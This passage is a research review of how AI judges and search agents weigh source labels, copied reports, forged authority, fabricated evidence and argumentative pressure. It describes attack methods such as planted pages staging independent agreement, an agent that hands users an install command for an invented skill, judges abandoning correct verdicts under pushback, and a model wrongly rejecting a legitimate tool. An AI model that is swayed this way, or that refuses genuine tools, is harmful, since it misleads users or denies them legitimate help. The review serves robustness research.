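Explanations written alongside a verdict have a similar problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) asked six models from 2024 and 2025 which of two texts was better and why. Each text had a label, and the models judged each pair again with the labels swapped. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. There were six kinds of label, giving the type of author, the date, or the author's age, education, gender or ethnicity. The table shows the results for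 three of these kinds on the stories. Each figure is how much more often, in percentage points, a model chose the first story when it had the favored label than when the second story had it.

| Judge | "2025" over "1950" | Human over AI author | Educated over uneducated author |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3 235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
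| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

A date of 1950 is a fair reason to doubt a scientific explanation, but it is hard to see why it should make a story worse. The date nevertheless decided most of Claude 3 Haiku's comparisons. Titles of authority also had an effect. On the factual questions, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 points between an "expert" and an "unknown" author, compared with 7 points between a "human" and an "unknown" one. Gender labels moved verdicts by at most 6 points and in no consistent direction, which could easily be chance with 100 pairs.

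The judges seldom mentioned the labels when explaining their choices of story. The highest rate was 13%, for Qwen3 235B and education, a label that had moved its choices by 74 points. On the factual questions, Qwen3 235B and Gemma 3 27B mentioned the author's education more often, in 76% and 58% of their explanations. They also mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% and 25% of explanations, although that label had almost no effect on their choices. An auditor who relied on these explanations would miss most of the labels that influenced the judges and might wrongly suspect that ethnicity had.

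### Human and AI authors

The preference for human authors also appears in newer models. In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 150 health questions from human professionals and from GPT-4o. They presented the same answers with the labels "Human Authored" and "AI-Generated" and asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to rate how much they trusted each one. All eight rated answers with the human label higher, and most of the differences were statistically significant.

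Forty people without medical backgrounds did the same task and showed the same preference, though it was small. They gave answers an average of 3.80 out of 5 with the human label and 3.67 with the AI label. When the researchers compared the answers by actual author instead of label, people rated GPT-4o's answers higher (3.85) than the professionals' (3.62), and so did the models. These ratings may not reflect quality, since lay readers cannot check medical advice and models tend to favor text written by models. If they do, the labels moved trust in the wrong direction.

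Eye-tracking showed that participants looked at the label more when it named a human author and at the answer more when it named an AI, so the human label may have led them to check the text less carefully. Sun and colleagues looked for a parallel in six open-weight models by measuring attention, the weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next step. Relative to its length, the label received more attention than the answer, and a human label received more than an AI label. The comparison with people is loose because a meaningless placeholder in the same position received the most attention, so a model can attend heavily to a label without trusting the text more.

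In a second experiment, source labels had much less effect on models. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked 505 people and three models to rate the logic of comments on news stories. Half the comments contained a fallacy. People gave the fallacious comments 3.35 out of 5 when they were labelled as written by a human and 2.53 when they were labelled as written by an AI. Ratings by GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not differ significantly between any two labels.

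Both experiments included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a difference between models is unlikely to fully explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks probably matters too. A judge can verify a fallacy by reading the comment, but it cannot tell from the text of a medical answer whether the advice is correct, so it has more reason to use the label. The statistics may also explain some of the gap, because Nahar and colleagues did find a small overall effect of labels on the models' ratings, which disappeared only when they compared labels two at a time.

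### Mastheads and websites

When a source is a real outlet, a model draws on what it remembers about that outlet. In *Brand-as-Memory*, Liao and Cao (2026) studied models that read images as well as text. They made screenshots of six dull news articles, on subjects such as reservoirs and rail, and changed only the masthead. They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B whether each screenshot showed a credible, trustworthy news source and compared the weight it gave to "yes" and "no."

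The result is in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no." It was +6.32 for *The New York Times* and −4.59 for the *National Enquirer*, a range of 10.91. For the same articles, the probability of "yes" fell from 99.8% to 1% between the two outlets. The order of the outlets largely matched their Media Bias/Fact Check ratings (rank correlation 0.88), but with only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

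Much of this response is appropriate, because the question was about the source and the masthead is excellent evidence about that. A test that also varied the article produced a more worrying result. One version of each story named its sources and cited public records, and the other gave the same facts with anonymous sourcing and sensational language. The poorly sourced version under a respected masthead scored +1.58, equivalent to 83% "yes." The well-sourced version under a disreputable masthead scored −1.00, or 27%. Overall, the masthead counted 1.79 times as much as the sourcing.

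The model could tell the two versions apart, because when Liao and Cao asked it whether the article cited specific sources, its answers depended on the article's text and barely changed with the masthead. A one-sentence instruction to judge by the evidence and ignore the outlet reduced the masthead's effect by 89%. Across seven small open-weight models, the ratio of the masthead's effect to the sourcing's effect ranged from 0.44 to 3.44, and the masthead had the larger effect in five of them. In every model, an author's byline or an authority quoted in the article had much less influence than the sourcing.

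*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) reports that models' preferences for particular sources sometimes completely override the content, and that simple prompts often fail to remove these preferences. Anyone relying on such a prompt would need to test it on the model and task in question.

Newer models also have these preferences when they search the web. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, 4,822 requests for products, places to stay and scholarly papers. The researchers compared items from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated each list so that every item appeared in every position. All 12 models favored some sites and avoided others, and these sites were largely the same across models.

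Song and colleagues measured how often this leads a model to choose a worse item for the user. They looked at pairs in which one item met one more requirement than the other and the model selected only one of the two. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when that item came from a favored site and the better one came from an avoided site. It did so 2% of the time when the sites were reversed, and 19% of the time when it had no clear preference between them.

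Some of those choices would be reasonable if items on a favored site were better in ways that a search result doesn't show. To test this, the researchers hid the sites' names, and the preference weakened. When they changed only the site name, every model selected the same item more often under a favored name than under an avoided one. Adding details missing from the search results also weakened the preference, which supports the idea that models rely on the source most when the text is incomplete.

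Like other cues, a source's name is weaker evidence when bad sources copy it, even if the outlet deserves its reputation. If 95% of what an outlet publishes is accurate, but 30% of the items that reach the judge under its name are forgeries with false content, only about 67% (0.95 × 0.7) of the items with that name are accurate. A web address supplied by the search tool is better evidence of origin than a logo in a screenshot or a name an author typed into a report, because a forger can copy a logo or type a name but normally can't publish at the outlet's address.

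### What independent agreement is worth

Agreement among sources can be much stronger evidence than any single source's name, provided the sources are not repeating one another. Suppose each of several outlets would report a claim 80% of the time if it were true and 20% if it were false, so that each independent report multiplies the odds by 4. If the odds start at 10 to 1 against the claim, three independent reports raise its probability from 9% to 86%. A single report raises it only to 29%, however many outlets reprint it unchecked.

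Two outlets' reports of a claim are independent only if, once we know whether the claim is true, learning that one outlet reported it does not make it more likely that the other did. Copying breaks this condition, as do a shared press release, a shared owner and an agreement to tell the same lie. Even two honest reporters who never speak to each other can break it by using the same faulty map. A copied report still adds evidence if the copier checks the story first. For example, if an editor would reprint 90% of true stories and 45% of false ones, a reprint doubles the odds that the story is true.

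The judge usually doesn't know whether outlets copied. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all of them simply follow the first, and a 90% chance that they work independently. If n outlets all report the claim, the odds should be multiplied by

(0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8ⁿ) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2ⁿ).

| Outlets, all reporting the claim | Certainly independent | 10% chance of copying | Certainly copied |
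|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 20 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 9 | 4 |

Even a small chance of copying removes most of the value of agreement and makes ten unanimous outlets weaker evidence than three. Ten independent outlets would all report a true claim only about 11% of the time, so when all ten agree, copying becomes a likely explanation. A judge that only counts reports will be most overconfident when the count is highest.

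### Copied news reports

Copying is common in the news. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English-language articles from 2017 to 2019 and found that 18.9% had a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is higher, because the sample contained only about 28% of the collection and left out many articles' near-copies. Of 150 matched pairs that the team classified, 52 were the same news-agency story, 40 came from outlets with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material and 27 were false matches.

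The team tested whether models treat copies of a report as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people and presented them as reports from invented outlets. Four models answered "true" or "false" to each claim, and the table shows the share they accepted as true. When a claim came without a report, no model accepted more than 1%.

| What the judge saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
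|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten copies from ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three differently worded reports from three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
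| Ten copies from ten outlets, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as lies, since they had no way to tell the two apart. Accepting a report about a stranger isn't necessarily a mistake, because many reports are true. Accepting a claim after three identical reports but not after one is more clearly a mistake. Llama 3.2 and phi4 did this for more than half of the lies. Gemini 2.5 Flash could rarely do this, because it accepted almost every claim after a single report.

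Forcing models to choose an answer hid much of the effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose increase from 64% to 76% was not statistically significant. When the team let models answer "unsure," Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the lies after seeing one report and was unsure about the other 89%. After seeing three copies, it accepted 59%. Going from one report to three copies raised phi4's acceptance from 33% to 96%.

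#### Telling the judge about the shared source

The note stated outright that the reports were reprints of one wire story. It had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded more when there were ten copies than when there were three. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected every lie, but comparison with the top row shows that a judge that counted the copies as one source should have fallen back to about 64%. Gemini 2.5 Pro also rejected every true claim with the note attached, so it treated the note as a warning about the story. When allowed to answer "unsure," it did so for every claim, which is much more reasonable.

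A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance in any of the four models. That is reassuring, because a dishonest source would be more likely to add that note than one calling independent reports copies. But someone who wanted to suppress a true story could use the second note. Describing three differently worded reports as rewrites of one story lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%.

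Llama 3.2 and phi4 also accepted the claim less often when shown ten copies of a report than when shown three. The calculation above shows that such a drop can be rational, but these two models ignored an explicit statement that the reports were copies, so they were probably not reasoning about copying. Some of phi4's answers to the longer prompts ran past the length limit, and the team counted these as not accepting the claim. Without them, phi4's acceptance rate for ten copies would be 61%.

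#### Repetition against a better source

Repetition can even outweigh a preference for official sources. In another part of their experiment, Schuster and colleagues set one table from a government agency against two identical tables from social media users. All 13 models now favored the social media version, with an average shift of 33.9 percentage points. When both tables came from the same user, the shift was still 30.0 points. When the table appeared only once, with both users named above it, the shift was 6.2 points. Most of the shift therefore came from repeating the text rather than from the second user's support, which was the only addition that might have provided more evidence.

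Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore repetition helped, but usually did not fully restore their original preferences. The team then trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer with and without repetition, and added a prompt about credibility. In a test of government sources against repeated claims with no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, but the model also lost over a quarter of its original preference for the government source.

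#### Removing copies before the judge sees them

A system can instead group the copies and show the judge one report from each group. Metales and colleagues tested this by inserting true and false claims into real news articles. Phi4 accepted 57% of the false claims that spread by copying when it saw every report, but 9% when it saw one per group. Its acceptance of true claims fell by only 2.4 percentage points. Llama 3.2 improved by a similar amount on false claims, but its acceptance of true claims fell by 10 points, because repetition had made it more likely to accept those too. The 9% is somewhat optimistic because the team used the same detector to find the copied articles for the test and to group them.

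A comparison of wording missed every copied article that a language model had rewritten. The team therefore also checked whether a later article contained new names, places or figures, as independent reporting usually does. With this check, phi4's acceptance of reworded lies fell from 67% to 14%, or to 34% if the rewriting model had invented extra details. But the check caught only 17% of articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists usually add their own details.

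Removing copied reports does little to help an AI judge that accepts the first report it reads. In a simulated news stream, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 75% of copied lies without this filter and 65% with it. The filter also doesn't help when sources agree on a lie and each write their own version, because there are no copies to remove. Phi4 accepted 62% of such lies without the filter and 61% with it.

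### Forged authority and staged agreement

Web search lets an attacker fake both a source's reputation and agreement among sources. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) introduces SearchGEO, a test of how often this leads a model to recommend the attacker's chosen product or service. The researchers wrote 44 requests for advice on health, finance, law and consumer technology. Thirteen models answered each request once with ordinary search results and six times with planted ones, for a total of 308 cases per model. The planted pages existed only inside the test, and the researchers assumed that an attacker could get them into the search results.

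Three kinds of attack used technical tricks, such as hiding text from human visitors, and each succeeded in at most 2.4% of cases on average. The other three manipulated how credible the evidence appeared. Their average success rates were 14.2% for a single page posing as an institution, 24.8% for three pages of different kinds that appeared to agree independently, and 37.2% for three pages linked by citations (a supposed authority, a review citing it and a forum post citing both).

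| Model | All attacks | Forged authority | Staged agreement | Authority and citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
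| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |

Attack success varied more between models than between types of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often identified the planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, so size is a poor guide to resistance when comparing models from different companies. Prompting models to scrutinize and cross-check their sources lowered the attacks' overall success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% for MiniMax M2.7.

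Of the citation attacks that did not win a recommendation, 15% still moved the answer toward the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

#### Models rating their own answers

A model has difficulty noticing that it has been misled. Chen and colleagues asked each model to rate the credibility of its own answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1. They compared these ratings with those of GPT-5.4 mini, which was given the questions and answers but was not told whether there had been an attack. When the attack had succeeded, the models rated their own answers 0.609 on average, while GPT-5.4 mini rated them 0.297. When it had failed, the two ratings were close, at 0.796 and 0.747.

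The outside rater, itself one of the models in the study, was not measuring truth. But its lower ratings show that the misled answers contained signs of a problem that another model could detect without seeing the search results. The original model would have missed much of this if asked to review its own work, perhaps because whatever made the planted pages convincing also made the answer convincing.

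#### Rejecting what is real

A judge that rejects everything will never accept a fake, so when attacks succeed 0% of the time, the judge also needs to be tested on something genuine. Chen and colleagues ran such a test with OpenClaw, a real open-source AI assistant that users can extend with add-ons called skills. They asked models for skills to handle ten sensitive jobs, such as payroll. With ordinary search results and no attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it denied that OpenClaw or a way to install such skills was legitimate. GPT-5.4 mini gave a suitable answer every time.

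The positions reversed with planted results. Claude rejected the invented skill in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4 mini accepted it in all ten and gave the user the command to install it. The team repeated the attack with six jobs for each of three assistants. GPT-5.4 mini accepted 17 of 18 invented skills, the larger GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

Neither model's result in the main test predicted this. Chen and colleagues note that GPT models ran few searches there, which suggests that they relied mostly on what they already knew. Such knowledge would help a model reject a fake health product when it knows the real ones, but would not help it judge a skill whose name it has never encountered. Claude's suspicion seems to have been narrow. Its false rejections stopped when the researchers changed four of the tasks so that the skill would only read information, and did not occur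 in small tests with another assistant or with ordinary developer tools.

### Distinct sources and repeated ones

Chen and colleagues also varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two distinct sources that appeared to agree, and 77% with three. Showing the same forged institution two or three times instead of once made almost no difference. This seems to contradict the experiment in which three copies of a report raised Llama 3.2's acceptance from 6% to 71%.

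The two experiments repeated different things. The copies that persuaded Llama 3.2 had identical text but appeared under three outlet names. When Metales and colleagues put all three copies under one name, which is closer to the repetition in SearchGEO, Llama 3.2 accepted none of the lies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted them about as often as after a single report. In both experiments, repeating one source had little effect on these models.

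Models differ in what they treat as a distinct source. Llama 3.2 responded to different outlet names, while Gemini 2.5 Pro responded more to different wording. The distinct sources in SearchGEO differed in both, so they could have persuaded either kind of judge. Some models respond to repetition alone. Phi4 went from 21% to 62% when one outlet's report appeared three times, and the models that Schuster and colleagues tested moved by 30 points when one user's table appeared twice. Those were all open-weight models, and the ones Schuster and colleagues tested had to choose between two contradictory tables, which may have made repetition more influential.

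None of these features shows that sources are independent. One attacker was behind all three "distinct" sources in SearchGEO, so together they deserved no more weight than one, and an attacker can easily produce new names and wording. In the citation attack, the pages visibly depended on one another, yet this attack had the highest average success rate. It also included a forged authority, which may explain some of its success. Metales and colleagues suggest looking at agency credits, who owns the outlets, when each report appeared and whether the reports share the same errors. A judge that receives only the names and text of a few search results can check for some shared errors, but it usually has no record of who owns the outlets or where each author got the story.

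## Evidence, citations and arguments offered in support

People who want a judge to believe a claim usually offer support for it, such as a citation, a test result or an argument. A supporting document is usually much better evidence than a description of one, because anyone can describe a document that doesn't exist.

Suppose 90% of true claims have a genuine supporting document, and 5% of false ones do. A judge that starts at even odds and opens the document should become 95% sure of the claim. Now suppose the judge can only read a description of the document, and people making false claims describe an invented document in 60% of the cases where no real one exists. Descriptions then accompany 62% of false claims, so the judge should be only 59% sure. An AI judge without access to the record can only read descriptions, however detailed they are.

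### Citations

A cited source may not exist, may be about something else, or may cover the right subject without supporting the claim. Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026), in *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, looked for all three problems in answers about rare nerve and muscle diseases. They wrote 36 clinical scenarios and told three models to cite an identifier from PubMed, an index of medical papers, for every claim. Working from memory, Claude Opus 4.6 produced 577 different identifiers, of which 88 belonged to relevant papers, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 34 did not exist. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 did slightly worse. Checking only that each identifier existed would have passed 94% of Opus's citations, although only 15% were relevant.

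The researchers then tested whether AI judges could tell well-sourced answers from badly sourced ones. GPT-4.1 answered each scenario in three ways: from memory, with medical texts to read, and with a database that linked each fact to a paper. GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3 Haiku scored the 108 answers for verifiability from 1 to 5. They later scored the answers again with a report that listed which cited identifiers existed, the titles of the papers and whether the papers were relevant.

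| How GPT-4.1 produced the answer | Score from the answer alone | Score with the citation report |
|---|---|---|
| From memory | 4.34 | 1.38 |
| With medical texts | 4.58 | 1.43 |
| With the linked database | 4.59 | 4.65 |

Without the report, the judges scored all three kinds of answer about the same and agreed with one another slightly less than they would by chance (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.09, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). With the report, alpha rose to 0.89. But the report came close to stating the right score, so the improvement shows only that the judges could use the results of a check they were given.

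Lack of access doesn't fully explain the first set of scores. When GPT-4.1 answered from memory, it gave only two different PubMed identifiers across all 36 scenarios. A judge could have seen that the answers had almost no traceable citations, yet the average score was 4.34. Three neurologists, who did not know which system wrote each answer, rated the database version 0.67 to 1.65 points higher for verifiability than the memory version. The AI judges date from 2024, and stronger models may at least notice when citations are missing.

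A relevant citation may still fail to support the claim. Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare 200 claims from the database version with the abstracts of the papers they cited. It found that the abstract directly supported 53% of the claims, contradicted 1%, and did neither for the other 46%, though the full paper might have. The report given to the judges covered whether the citations existed and were relevant, but not whether they supported the claims, so a score of 4.65 is possible even if the cited abstracts don't establish many of the claims.

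### Fabricated evidence

The citations above were mostly careless mistakes, but Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied deliberately misleading evidence in *The Facade of Truth*. They used GPT-4.1 to distort real news articles into 4,800 false claims of varying subtlety, and then to draft supporting evidence, such as expert statements and leaked reports. GPT-4.1 also checked and revised the drafts over several rounds to remove conflicts with well-known facts.

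Seven models, counting Qwen-turbo with and without reasoning as two, rated how much they believed each claim on a scale of 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings for the subtlest claims.

| Model | Claim alone | With first-draft evidence | With evidence after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.94 | 1.72 | 3.91 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.39 | 2.27 | 4.07 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.00 | 1.79 | 3.39 |
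| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.90 | 2.02 | 3.69 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2.56 | 2.68 | 3.85 |
| Qwen-turbo with reasoning | 2.03 | 2.15 | 4.05 |
| Qwen-turbo without reasoning | 2.09 | 2.23 | 3.36 |

The first drafts had little effect, and they made GPT-5 more skeptical. One round of rewriting raised GPT-5's rating to 3.57. A test that uses only crude fabrications would therefore make these models look much harder to fool than they are.

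Wan and colleagues report that belief rose by 93% on average across all levels of subtlety. This is a relative increase, not the share of claims that the models believed. In the table, the average increase is 1.6 points out of a possible 4. The scale starts at 1, and the same 1.6 points would be a larger percentage increase if it started at 0.

Reasoning did not make Qwen-turbo more resistant to the refined evidence. With reasoning, it was slightly more skeptical of the claim alone, but about 0.7 points more credulous after reading the evidence. The researchers suggest that reasoning models pay more attention to whether evidence is coherent than to whether it is true. That would explain the result, but they base it on only one model. They also argue that larger models are more susceptible, because Qwen2.5 72B ended with higher ratings than the 32B version. But the 72B version also started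 higher, and the evidence raised its ratings less, by 1.29 points compared with 1.79.

Some increase in belief is reasonable, since human experts also found 89.5% of the fabricated evidence credible. All the claims in this experiment were false, so it cannot show whether the models respond too strongly to evidence in general, but it does show what a determined liar could achieve. The fabricated evidence also changed 29% of GPT-5's recommendations across 800 requests, sometimes replacing cautious suggestions with risky ones.

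A model's prior knowledge gives it some protection against false evidence. When Ahmed and colleagues inserted 15 false medical statements into the evidence supplied to GPT-4.1, the model still gave the correct answer in 12 cases. It adopted two errors outright, both about treatment. One was that steroids harm patients with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, for whom they are a standard treatment.

#### Warning the judge

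As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a second model describe what the evidence seemed intended to achieve, and placed that description before the evidence as a warning. This lowered belief by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models. For the subtlest claims, a warning from GPT-4.1 reduced GPT-5's rating from 3.91 to 2.81, still well above the 1.94 it gave with no evidence. Warnings from GPT-5 reduced the rating only to 3.37. GPT-4.1 had also written the fabrications, which may have helped it recognize them.

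To show that a model can recognize deceptive intent, the researchers asked GPT-5 whether each piece of evidence was meant to support its claim, and it said yes about 99% of the time. But honest evidence is also meant to support its claim, so a yes doesn't show that the model recognized deception. The remedy may work only by making the judge more suspicious of everything, and results for false claims alone cannot rule this out. In the experiment with copied news reports, a note about a shared source led Gemini 2.5 Pro to reject the true claims along with the false ones.

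### Explanations

A reader can check some explanations without outside records, for example by following the steps of a calculation. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measured how much this helps. They showed 40 answers to competition mathematics problems to 19 students and three small models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). The table shows how often each group correctly judged whether an answer was right.

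| Who judged | Answer alone | Answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 84% | 81% |
| Models answering immediately | 55% | 85% |
| Models that reasoned first | 85% | 91% |

The students could already work out most of the answers, and the explanations did not help them. The models that answered immediately improved a great deal, but only to about the level the same models reached when they reasoned for themselves. Their starting figure is also artificially low, because the researchers chose the problems so that models answering immediately would misjudge about half of them.

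Zhu and colleagues compared explanations from different models using a score that readers cannot raise just by trusting a model that is usually right. They split the answers into four groups, based on whether the answer was right and whether a reader had judged it correctly without the explanation. The score is the reader's average accuracy across the four groups, weighted equally. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing, however often the model is right.

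The researchers compared seven models, from 7-billion-parameter open models to Grok-4, on five sets of questions. More accurate models tended to give less useful explanations by this score, mainly because readers caught fewer of their wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models make their remaining mistakes on harder questions. The score accounts for difficulty only roughly, by separating answers a reader could judge unaided from those a reader could not.

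Training had a similar effect within a single model, where the questions stayed the same. Developers trained Tulu 3.1 8B first on example answers and then on people's preferences between answers. After the second stage, readers' accuracy fell from 72% to 60% on wrong answers to school mathematics problems that readers had misjudged without an explanation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training removed clues to the mistakes by making all the explanations more fluent, including those for wrong answers.

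Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help readers. Adding cautious language where the model was least confident did not reliably help either, because the model's confidence poorly predicted its mistakes. Adding new information did help. For mathematics, the researchers compared each answer with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out the disagreements, which raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08. For factual questions, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 check each statement and mark the doubtful ones, which raised scores by 0.03 to 0.09.

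### Challenges after the verdict

An argument can also come after the judge has decided, as when a seller appeals a poor rating. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs, giving 200 verdicts. When they repeated the question, two verdicts changed, and when they neutrally invited the judge to reconsider, none did. When they argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% changed. Challenges that said outside experts disagreed changed 74% of verdicts, more than challenges that offered reasons.

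To see whether the changes were improvements, they compared the verdicts with human preferences, which were available for 86 of the pairs. Challenges corrected 54% of the verdicts that disagreed with the human choice, but also overturned 45% of those that agreed with it. Because about 68% of the verdicts had initially agreed, 64% of the changes were for the worse. Human preference is the standard these judges are supposed to reproduce, though it is not the same as truth.

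In a second experiment, the challenge favored an answer picked without regard to the judge's first choice. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges were no more likely to end up with the favored answer than when asked neutrally to reconsider. The pressure seems to have made their verdicts less stable without moving them toward that answer. The 49% figure therefore applies when someone always argues against the verdict, as a losing party would.

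Verdicts also change in newer models. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on borderline cases such as whether a text was toxic or written by AI. Repeating the prompt or making harmless changes to it altered 2–9% of verdicts. On yes-or-no questions, a single message claiming that three reviewers disagreed changed 32% of verdicts, and repeating it for ten turns changed 44%. An AI persuader that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 31% after one turn and 55% after ten.

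Choosing borderline cases raised some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, the share of verdicts changed by scripted challenges was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the AI persuader's share was about the same. Disagreement among the nine judges before any challenge was the best warning sign that a verdict would change. Similarly, Dutta and Moharir found that 75% of verdicts changed where their two judges had initially disagreed, compared with 43% where they had agreed. Their judges' stated confidence did not help predict changes, since it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100.

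Where the Meta researchers knew the right answer, 56–63% of the verdict changes caused by scripted challenges were for the worse, as were 70% of those caused by the AI persuader. They conclude that the judges' tendency to please affects their changes more than accurate reassessment does. But these percentages depend on how often the judges were right initially. On yes-or-no questions, if a judge was right 60% of the time and then changed verdicts at random, 60% of its changes would also be for the worse.

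Two models that change their answers equally often can do so in quite different ways. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, ran about 760,000 controlled trials on eleven frontier models. They found one model that reworked the problem and corrected itself, and another that abandoned correct answers without showing any work. The models most affected by a flat assertion of the opposite verdict were not generally those most affected by a challenge that asserted nothing. How a judge handles one kind of pushback is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle other kinds.

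### Advocates before an AI judge

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the real judges had disagreed. Four models of differing skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 AI judge configurations, with different models and reasoning settings, decided the cases. Unlike in a debate, the advocates did not respond to each other.

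The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so each should have won about half its cases if the merits alone decided the outcome. The stronger advocate won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on the judge. In the most uneven matches, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

Suttle and Lillis also tested the judges by reversing the order of the parties, and by presenting an argument for only one side, either on its own or as a reply to the judge's earlier decision. The table shows five of the judges.

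| Judge | Wins by the stronger advocate in the most uneven match | Results changed by reversing the order | Decisions changed by a one-sided argument | The same, as a reply to the judge's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% | 59% |
| GPT-5 nano | 63% | 58% | 82% | 77% |

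(The figures for Gemini, GPT-5.1 and Claude are for the higher reasoning setting, and those for GPT-5 nano are for the lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last three columns.)

GPT-5 nano seems to have resisted skilled advocates only because it could not tell good arguments from bad ones, although the first column alone makes it look like the most independent judge. Reversing the order of the parties changed its decision more than half the time, and a one-sided argument usually persuaded it. So when a judge rarely changes its mind, it may have sound views of its own, or it may not be following the argument.

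Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its decision in 11% of cases when it saw the opposing argument alone, but in 55% when the argument came as a reply to its own earlier decision. The argument was just as good in both cases, so the difference probably reflects a tendency to defer to the user. GPT-5.1 changed its decision slightly less often when it saw its earlier decision.

The content of the arguments mattered to some extent. When two copies of the same model argued against each other and only one had a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight comparisons. The advantage was usually small, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates who compared the advocates' arguments both rated GPT-5.1 highest, as the AI judges did. Neither rated GPT-4o lowest, whereas the AI judges consistently found it the least persuasive. The graduates agreed with each other on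 only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are also a weak standard.

### When a judge should change its mind

A judge that never yields to argument is also a bad judge. Suttle and Lillis cite the legal principle that a decision-maker must hear both sides, which would be pointless if neither side could persuade it. An advocate may raise a fact or a rule that the judge had overlooked. If true positions usually have better arguments, a judge that responds to good arguments will be right more often, and training it to hold firm would make it less accurate.

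To separate good judgment from weakness, an experimenter can test whether a judge moves more for true positions than for false ones. The test can use claims whose answers are known, with equally capable advocates arguing for the true position in some cases and the false one in others. Dutta and Moharir's judges narrowly pass. They gave way in 54% of cases when the challenger was right, by the human standard, and in 45% when the challenger was wrong.

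Passing by a small margin is not enough to make challenges useful. Suppose a judge is right in a share *a* of cases, and that challenges correct a share *c* of its wrong verdicts and overturn a share *h* of its right ones. If someone challenges every verdict, accuracy improves only when

(1 − a) × c > a × h.

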